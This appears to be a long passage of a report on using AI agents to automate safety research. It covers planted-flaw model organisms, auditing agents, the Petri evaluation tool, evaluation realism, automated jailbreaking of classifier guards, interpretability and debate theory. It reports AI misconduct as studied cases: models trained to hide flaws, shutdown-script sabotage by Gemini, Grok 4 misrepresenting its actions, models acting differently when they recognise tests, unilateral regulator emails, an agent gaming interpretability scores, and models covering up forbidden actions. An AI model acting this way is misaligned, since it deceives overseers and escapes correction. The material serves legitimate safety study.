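Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 flawed models. One gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The process has four steps:

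1. AI models produce training data. In one version, a Claude model acts out the flaw in 3,000 conversations, and the researchers add 3,000 ordinary ones so that the finished model usually behaves normally. In the other, the data consists of 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model showed the flaw.
2. The researchers train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on this data.
3. The trained model often admits its flaw when asked, so it needs further training to keep the secret. An automated attacker extracts confessions from a model playing the same role, another model rewrites them to remove the admission, and the flawed model trains on the rewritten answers. A stricter version also penalizes the original confessions.
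4. An automated test creates 50 scenarios that should bring out the flaw, and a classifier checks how often it appears.

Combining 14 flaws with two kinds of data and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models. People chose the flaws and designed the process, while AI models wrote and graded most of the material. An agent could probably repeat the process for a new flaw from a short description. Agents are also well suited to ablations, which remove or change one ingredient to see what difference it makes, because each variant can be trained separately.

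### What agents find when they audit

Planting flaws in a model also lets researchers measure how well auditors find them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 test on a model with a hidden goal. Three of four human teams had found the goal in an earlier exercise. A single AI agent found it 13% of the time, and failed mostly because it fixated on its first ideas. When many agents investigated in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

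Sheshadri and colleagues tested far more models. Their auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the flaw, and an AI classifier counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. Human auditors could not have done this, because they can't investigate a model again once they know its flaw.

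With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many text openings, let the target continue each one, and passed the results to the agent. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards, so current agents would probably do better. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which one was right.

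The best tool succeeded mainly on models trained on documents, where it found the flaw more than 80% of the time. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter secrecy training, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Continuing a text may be a good way to expose a flaw that the model learned from texts. A team that tested the tool only on document-trained models would have badly overrated it. Nobody knows which kind of model organism is closest to a naturally misaligned model.

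### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small part of what a model represents. A flaw that emerged over months of ordinary training could be spread much more widely.

The training can also damage the model in unrelated ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists eleven earlier projects that all measured whether the planted behavior was present, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues checked 80 published organisms that make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score, and a measure of how natural the reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. One organism had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no reasons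 when an auditor asked for them.

This damage can change the result of an audit. In both published collections that Wang and colleagues examined, one interpretability tool recovered the planted behavior better from organisms that had stayed closer to the original model. A tool that fails on a damaged organism might still work on a realistic one.

Wang and colleagues recommend blending the flawed model back toward the original:

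new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × flawed weights

The flaw is at full strength when *q* = 1 and gone when *q* = 0. Agents could easily search for a value that keeps the flaw while restoring normal conversation, because both are measurable. Building organisms would then be close to an outcome-gradable task, one that a trusted measure can score automatically. But the measures compare the organism with a healthy model, and they can't show whether its flaw resembles one that would arise naturally.

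A better test is to develop a detection method on planted flaws and then try it on natural ones. Kane, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They train a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior and measure how fast the model learns it. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behavior faster than one without it.

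For each of five planted flaws, this method could tell models with the flaw from models without it, but ten standard attacks could not. Kane and colleagues also tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the available parameters brought out 64% as much of this behavior as training all of them did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also picked out Gemma, an open model that tends to express distress in long conversations.

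That result is encouraging, but it covers only two natural behaviors, both of which researchers already knew about. An auditor can only use the method to test for a behavior they already suspect. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Agents could run it on thousands of suspected behaviors if somebody supplied a good list.

### How Petri runs an audit

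Petri, the audit tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their safety fixes, automates most of a behavioral evaluation. Before such tools, researchers had to build a test environment, write the cases, run the model and read the transcripts themselves. Petri's first version let them test an idea about a model's behavior within minutes, according to Anthropic's *Petri*.

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create. For example, the seed may describe a user asking a coding assistant to fix a real bug in a program without changing a test that no correct program could pass. An auditor model writes the assistant's instructions, plays the user, and invents the output of any tool the assistant uses. If the assistant behaves well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception,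 cooperation with misuse and other behavior.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every tested model, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Researchers who looked into Grok 4's high score for deceiving users found that the model repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to keep it independent of AI companies.

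Agents can also write more specialized evaluations. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, an agent built evaluations from descriptions of behaviors. In 88% of runs, the evaluation correctly distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. Agents can also create many versions of a scenario by systematically varying its details. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether a model would sabotage safety research. It varied the research goal, the method, whether the research could lead to the model being replaced, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. With ten goals and eight methods, these four factors would give 320 combinations.

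Petri mostly tests what its seeds describe, though. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the default seeds covered a fairly narrow range of situations, many of them high-stakes chances for sabotage. When Anthropic's researchers write new seeds, they spend most of their time thinking of behaviors and situations worth testing. Then they read the transcripts and rewrite any seed that the auditor misunderstood.

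### Why validity is expensive to check

An evaluation is valid if its score predicts how the model will act in real use. Bowkis and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how an agent could make one invalid without anyone noticing. The agent writes an evaluation for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py. If the tested model can see the file name, it can tell that it is being tested for scheming. The program runs without errors and the model gets a good score. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can recognize who wrote a text from clues that people miss, so the leak may be much less obvious than a file name.

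Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they recognize a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, one speaker describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehavior increased after researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has published an example of a model speculating that another AI might grade its answer for believability, or that the grader might look for certain keywords.

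Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A stricter measure is the realism win rate, which is how often a judge model picks an audit transcript as more realistic than a transcript of real use. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit about half the time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the tested model as the judge and found rates far below half. They then had the auditor draft several versions of each message and revise them with feedback from a copy of the tested model.

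| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With revised messages | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Agents can work on making audits more realistic because realism now has a score, but an audit can gain realism by drifting away from its purpose. The revised audits followed their seeds less closely, especially for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 gave the feedback, only about 9% of its critiques took the audit's goal into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had a related problem with Petri 2.0. Its changes cut remarks about being tested by a median of 47% on Claude models, but they also made opportunities to misbehave harder to notice. Some models overlooked them, so a lower rate of misbehavior may mean only that the model didn't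 notice the opportunity.

Interpreting a score can require reading the transcripts. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behavior in the realistic audits, but after examining the transcripts, Ahlqvist and colleagues concluded that much of its earlier score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had found wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The realistic audits no longer created that situation, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the model behaves better in realistic settings. The audits also revealed a new problem with Sonnet 4.6, which often went along with harm hidden in routine work, even when it had identified the harm in its reasoning.

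In some cases, giving the auditor real deployment materials improves realism more than better writing does. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. In five scenarios about cheating on programming tests, this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the tested model cheated about as often as before. In a scenario where the model could stop its own shutdown, the same materials left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it to 19%. Some situations look like tests however well the auditor sets them up, and the judge tended to mistake even real users' harmful requests for tests.

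A newer approach starts from a recording of real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses ordinary public coding sessions, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the beginning. This should remove many artificial details, though whatever the auditor adds can still look out of place. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the material that people supply can also affect what the auditor elicits, so a team should try several sets before trusting a measured rate.

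AI can do part of the work of checking evaluations. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models look for faults in published tests of AI agents. On BIXBench, a set of biology data-analysis tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the known faults from the task definitions alone, and 87.5% when they also saw summaries of how an agent had tackled the tasks. A careful reader can find faults of this kind, such as ambiguous instructions, in the test itself. But reading a test can't establish whether a good score on a simulated shutdown predicts good behavior in a real one, because the evidence that would settle this comes from situations nobody wants to create.

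### Red teaming has a clearer score

The search for jailbreaks is the easiest kind of red teaming to automate. Companies often protect a model with classifier guards, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. An attacker tries to get a useful answer to a forbidden question past these guards. Someone still has to judge whether the answer is useful, but comparing it with a known correct answer is much easier than deciding whether a model is scheming. A single success also proves that the weakness exists, regardless of how many attempts failed.

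People used to make jailbreak attempts in large numbers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected Claude model in a public challenge in early 2025. Four teams shared $55,000 for passing all eight levels. Anthropic has since run further bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.

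In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed everything its bounty participants could find together, and had moderate confidence of doing so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal in October. Anthropic compared the system with bounties that had run from April to September against the guards for biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of guards, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

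This is the clearest case in safety research of an automated system outperforming a large group of skilled people, but it is narrow. The same eight questions recur across the three guards, so the 24 comparisons are not independent, and the original goal also covered chemical weapons. The announcement gives neither the system's cost nor the amount of human work behind it. The comparison also can't show how many weaknesses both sides missed.

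Robustness research, which tries to make models and guards withstand such attacks, can use the results directly. Agents can attack a guard, add the successful attacks to its training data, retrain it and attack again. As with safety training, the score must cover both how many attacks succeed and how many harmless requests the guard blocks. A team that measures both can hand most of this loop to agents. People still have to decide which questions are dangerous and how often the guard may block harmless ones, such as those from biology students.

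Red teaming an argument is much harder to score than jailbreaking, where success is visible. Anthropic also planned to test its case for Claude's alignment thoroughly, probably by checking whether its assessment would catch models deliberately built to fool it. For such a test, someone has to imagine how a misaligned model might pass the assessment, then build one realistic enough for the result to be informative. In October 2026, when it announced that it had met the jailbreak goal, Anthropic retired the goal that included this plan. It had done some of these tests with model organisms, but less extensively than intended.

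### When more output helps

Large numbers of mediocre attempts are most useful in jailbreak research, because only the best attempt counts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. The other attempts use compute, but nobody has to read them as long as the scoring program is reliable. Copies of one agent tend to try similar things, so the real chance would be lower, and a team gains more from adding different attackers than from adding copies.

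Giving an auditing agent extra material can make it less accurate. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of 50 Petri transcripts for each model, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The summaries helped with some flaws, such as deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it identified models that put animal welfare first in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Pooling the findings of many agents worked better in Anthropic's 2025 test, where each agent had investigated the target itself.

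The danger with model organisms is counting variants that don't work. When Kane and colleagues tried their method on the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, they filtered the models by how clearly each showed its planted behavior, then tested seven. A team that skipped this step might blame a detector for missing flaws that were barely there. A hundred variants are more useful than ten only if each passes a check for the flaw and for general damage. Agents can run both checks, so making more variants still helps, although a hundred variants made with one recipe provide little evidence about flaws that arise in another way.

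Running more evaluations reduces random error but not errors that all the runs share. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of recognizable tests and 5% of real cases. Running a hundred times as many tests makes the estimate of 1% ten times more precise, but it is still four percentage points too low. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two uses of about the same amount of extra compute on Petri. Giving the auditor many more attempts turned up more concerning behavior, while revising each message made the audits more realistic. They favor more attempts for finding bad behavior in current models, which rarely seem to game the tests, and more realism where gaming is a concern.

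Large evaluations also take up reviewers' time. Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviors, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. Suppose agents generate 10,000 conversations, 20 of which show a real problem, and the judge catches all 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Someone then has to read about 220 transcripts, which takes about 37 hours at ten minutes each. With ten times as many conversations, the reading takes about 370 hours, and most of the additional problems may be repeats of the first 20. At that point, a better judge or a new kind of scenario would help more than another batch of conversations.

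## Interpretability as a whole research program

Agents can run any number of behavioral tests, but these tests show only how a model acts in situations that somebody thought to create. Interpretability researchers instead study the model's internals, hoping to recognize a hidden goal before the model acts on it. Agents now carry out many of the steps toward understanding a model, some of them well, but it is much less clear how anyone would know when they had understood it.

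### The steps, in one small example

The small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers traced this prediction to a circuit, a small part of the model that does one job. This circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another.

| Step | In the example |
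|---|---|
| Find the components | Identify the attention heads that affect the prediction |
| Label them | Some heads respond to a name that appears twice; others copy a name to the end |
| Trace how they interact | The heads that detect the repeated "John" feed others that turn attention away from it, so the copying heads pick "Mary" |
| Test the explanation by intervening | Replace one head's output with its output on a different sentence and see whether the prediction changes |
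| Decide whether the model is understood | Judge whether the explanation covers everything that matters |

### Components and labels, 2023 to 2025

Finding a circuit by hand took several people a lot of time. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues wrote a program that tests the connections between a model's components one by one. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a different sentence, and discards the connection if the model's output hardly changes. For a task about comparing years, the program kept 68 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

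A circuit is hard to read if each component is involved in several unrelated concepts, as neurons often are. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *h* is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in the text, *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction that represents one feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is. Nearly all the *z* values are zero. Anthropic published results for a one-layer model in October 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 in its interpretability publication, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. This method turned much of the search for components into a training run.

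A dictionary can contain more than 100,000 features, far too many for people to label. In 2023, OpenAI automated this kind of labeling for neurons. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on other texts, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how well these predictions matched the neuron's real activity. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in a larger version of GPT-2, and only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or higher.

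In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a single prompt and the model's response. People still had to interpret the resulting graphs. Anthropic's researchers reported gaining a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

A labeling program works from the results people give it, but an agent can also decide what to test next. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components, 8 to 64 per circuit, that people had already identified in six published analyses. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments and revised the hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls in total. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 compared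 the explanations with the published ones.

The agent's explanations often matched. But a simpler system, in which Claude explained one fixed batch of results in a single pass, did about equally well, so letting the agent design experiments did not clearly improve its explanations.

Matching published answers is also weak evidence of skill. Opus 4.1 could recite the Mary and John circuit from memory, including the positions of its heads. Its accuracy fell sharply when random noise made up more than 70% of the experimental results, so it did not rely on memory alone. The published answers can be wrong, too. Earlier researchers labeled one head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 new texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. Scoring against the published answers would penalize an agent for correctly rejecting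 this label.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They use many such swaps to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent's best run beat the published grouping on three tasks, although the best of many runs is partly luck. A good score shows that the heads in a group behave alike, but the agent's description of what they do could still be wrong.

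*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a narrower job with a clearer score. Each agent had to search a dictionary of 131,072 features in the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings. The agent wrote test texts, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature. Each agent went through the same 20 concepts three times. The top-scoring agent differed across most of the measures.

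| Measure | What it measures | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with the rest of the dictionary | 75.4 | 100 |
| Selectivity | How well it separates texts with the concept from texts without it | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering | How much more of the concept appears in the model's output when researchers amplify the feature | 31.5 | 57.8 |
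| Overall | Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at finding features that change what the model does. But the agents' tool only showed how features responded to texts, so the agents had to submit a feature without testing its effect on the model. Some of the expert features also came from a public collection of steering presets, which presumably gave them an advantage on this measure. Agents that could test steering might close much of the gap with the expert features.

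Agents misread evidence they already have, which a better tool would not prevent. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared one sentence in three languages, but then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). It was careful on another task, where it rejected a supposed "cat" feature because the feature responded even more to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. GLM-5.2 tested a candidate feature for clinical symptoms and found that it responded strongly to a medical history without any symptoms. GLM-5.2 called this response negligible in its report, so someone who read only the report would have missed the problem.

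*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found similar faults in longer pieces of agent-written interpretability research, which failed the check for sufficient justification 23.3% of the time. Such faults are hard to find without rerunning the experiments, and agents can help with the reruns.

Audits of model organisms are easier to score. In 2026, Anthropic gave auditing agents natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state in ordinary words. These agents were better at finding the root cause of planted misalignment than agents given the other tools tested. Unlike earlier agents, they didn't need the data that had caused the misalignment. This is an advance on a 2025 agent that found a hidden goal in only 13% of its solo investigations, although the two results aren't directly comparable.

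The descriptions may still be wrong. The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the internal state produced a description. A false lead eventually becomes obvious in an audit of a planted flaw, but it may end up in the conclusion when investigating a real incident.

### When the score improves but understanding doesn't

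Sparse autoencoders gave interpretability researchers a number to improve, much like the loss in capabilities research. They can replace a model's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

loss recovered = (loss without the state − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the state − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, and it rises to 10.0 when researchers remove the internal state and to 2.4 when they use the reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95% of the loss. This score overstates how complete the reconstruction is, because removing the state ruins the model and even a poor reconstruction scores high by comparison. In 2024, OpenAI found that when it passed GPT-4's internal state through a sparse autoencoder, the model performed like one trained with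 about a tenth of the compute. The reconstruction therefore lost much of what made GPT-4 better than a considerably weaker model.

The score is also an average, so a rare feature barely affects it. A feature for "nobody is monitoring this" might be active on one token in 10,000. If it contributed as much variation when active as an average token's entire internal state, it would still account for only about 0.01% of the variation across all tokens. An autoencoder could leave it out and reconstruct up to 99.99% of the total, even if this feature determined whether the model sabotaged its work.

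People have already spent months improving such scores without learning much. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error meant for its goals. The team learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

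A thousand agents could repeat this mistake much faster. They could produce bigger dictionaries, more labels and better reconstruction scores every day, and researchers might still not know whether the tools could find a deceptive model.

Agents can also exploit a score that is supposed to measure interpretability directly. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent spent 50 to 200 rounds designing simple prediction models that would do well on interpretability tests. Its instructions explicitly prohibited writing the test answers into a model without building a real one. These models are much simpler than language models, where an agent could presumably find subtler tricks.

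### Full reverse-engineering

The most ambitious aim in interpretability is to reverse-engineer a whole model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of the "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

If this research program succeeded, it would also make other research easier to automate. Researchers who know for certain what one component does can use that knowledge to check explanations of connected components. Better tools would make each later result easier to verify, and a complete account of an agent's goals could show whether its research is honest. This is a good reason to devote a lot of agent labor to interpretability, even if the first results have no practical use.

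Mistakes can accumulate in the same way, though. If each label is right 95% of the time and an explanation depends on 20 labels with independent errors, all 20 are right only about 36% of the time. Agents would need a reliable way to catch wrong labels early, and reconstruction scores don't provide one.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and gave several technical reasons:

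- Models pack many concepts into the same components and spread them over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders still have a significant reconstruction error, with no sign of it going away.
- When researchers disable one component, others often make up for it, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the component did.
- Newer models reason at length, use tools and work over many turns, which makes the whole computation far more complicated.

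The team also saw new opportunities to study real systems, since recent models recognize tests, hack their rewards and show hints of scheming. The team now picks a practical goal and a proxy task that it can test on current models and that should track progress toward the goal. One such task is working out a model organism's hidden goal.

The main example used by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in its alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognizing them. Researchers compared the model's internal state on a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran, and the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. This worked even though nobody had a complete explanation of how the model recognizes tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic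 Interpretability*, Nanda says sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Some problems don't require looking inside the model. In a case from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its math problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the instructions conflicted. When they told the model that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

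### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team shifted its priorities substantially toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalize.

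Lindsey's reasons are more about what safety teams urgently need. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Finally, Anthropic wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, because alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

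These investigations are harder to automate than audits of planted flaws. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a security hole in important monitoring code. The model may have done this deliberately or out of confusion, and a company is unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous case for one or the other. Agents could run hundreds of variations of the incident to see which details change the model's behavior. But there is no known answer about the model's reasoning to check the results against, so people have to judge whether the case is convincing.

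### What the practical approach does to automation

Proxy tasks make interpretability much easier to automate. If the task is to stop a model from acting differently in tests, agents can try prompting, steering, classifiers and sparse autoencoders, and keep whatever works. Researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to do, which Google DeepMind already counts as progress.

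Agents may optimize a proxy task without achieving its purpose. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made up of such cases but fail on a model that lies strategically. An agent could find this shortcut within hours, so a proxy task needs held-out tests, just as a safety benchmark does.

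Scoring methods on practical tasks may also push out research that leads to understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than black-box methods but have to beat them on the same tasks. Only the interpretability methods that succeed remain in use, whether or not they explain anything. Agents would probably strengthen this effect. If prompting scores better today, an agent has no reason to develop a tool that might be needed later, when a model's written reasoning is no longer informative.

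One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects more broadly that people who make the most important discoveries can rarely say in advance how those discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that this might be true and wants some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, but thinks there is already too much of it relative to its value. It advises researchers to explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that confirms the finding. Agents might do that exploring in a day, which would make long shots quicker to try, but someone would still have to recognize which of many odd observations are important.

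### How much of the program agents could run

Agents can already do most of the work of finding components, labeling them and running interventions, if someone checks their interpretation of the results. The last step in the table, deciding whether the model is understood, depends on what the understanding is for. If a team only wants to know whether a method solves a particular task, it can measure success, and agents could run the whole cycle. People would choose the task and check that it is still relevant to safety.

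Full reverse-engineering has no such stopping point, because nobody has a trusted test for whether an explanation is complete. Researchers could require agents to predict the result of each intervention before running it, which would expose many bad explanations. But even 1,000 correct predictions on randomly chosen inputs would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, and a mechanism for sabotage could activate on a much smaller share of inputs than that. Researchers could also hide mechanisms in a model and check whether the agents' explanation includes them, although planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones.

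So the steps of full reverse-engineering can be automated well before the program as a whole. By the test in the third section, the steps are mostly labor-limited, while deciding when a model is understood is insight-limited. A team with many agents and few researchers should first give the agents investigations that end in a measurable result, such as finding a planted goal or changing a behavior on new prompts. It should compare the agents' methods with simple prompting and test them on unpublished circuits. The researchers' own time is better spent working out what would count as understanding a model, because without that, having more labels is hard to interpret.

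## Theory and conceptual research

What counts as understanding a model is a theoretical question. Theory includes three activities, though people often talk about it as a single one that takes deep thought and little compute. Agents are far better at one of the three than at the others.

| Activity | Alignment example | How people settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated result | Show that an honest debater can always win under certain rules | With a proof, which a computer can check |
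| Formalization | Say what "deceptive alignment" means precisely enough to test for it | Partly with tests, partly by asking whether the definition captures the original worry |
| Judging arguments | Decide whether a safety argument is strong enough to justify releasing a model | By thinking and arguing until the decision is due |

### What AI proved in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

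That same month, OpenAI's AI solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces that can have any number of dimensions. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch asked whether one can always get from any corner of a polyhedron to any other along at most *n* − *d* edges, where *n* is the number of faces and *d* the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, so researchers asked the weaker question of whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* is always enough. They disagreed about the likely answer. No such polynomial exists, and the proof has passed Lean's checks. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, writes of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many related to questions he had posed or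 studied.

AI has been just as productive in theoretical computer science, the field alignment theorists borrow from most. As of October 7, *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in that field from an unreleased OpenAI model, including work on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Only some of the results come with a Lean version, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could have issues, so people still have to read those proofs.

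This happened sooner than alignment researchers expected. In March 2026, Africa tentatively estimated that well-scoped theory might be automated 6 to 12 months after machine learning experiments. The best model at the time solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that take about a week each. Theorists planning work for agents should now assume that agents can attempt any precisely stated problem, including ones that people have failed to solve for decades.

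### A theorem about debate

Research on debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, provides an example of an alignment theorem. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that nobody can find the faulty one, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. According to the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), this problem can make honesty intractably harder than deception in some debates.

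*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the faulty step. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues from there. The paper proves two properties of this game:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover who breaks the claim into solvable parts, in a stable way, can always win against a dishonest estimator.
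- **Soundness:** an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

An argument is stable if small changes in the estimated probabilities of its steps don't overturn its conclusion. For example, suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true. Its conclusion is about 90% likely if each step is 99.99% likely, but only 37% likely if each step is 99.9% likely. Hardly any judge could tell these two estimates apart for a single step, so the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

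Agents could probably prove many more results like these. UK AISI has published a list of open problems on debate. One is to find protocols that provably lead to honest or correct answers with tighter limits on the players' computing power. Another is to find a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training never reinforces it. A third is to find a way, similar to error correction in computing, to turn unstable arguments in ordinary language into stable ones.

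These problems are less fully specified than the Riemann hypothesis. Most require a new protocol and then a proof, and the third also requires someone to define stability for an argument written in English. Agents can invent thousands of protocols, but they can discard the ones that fail only after someone has defined what counts as failure.

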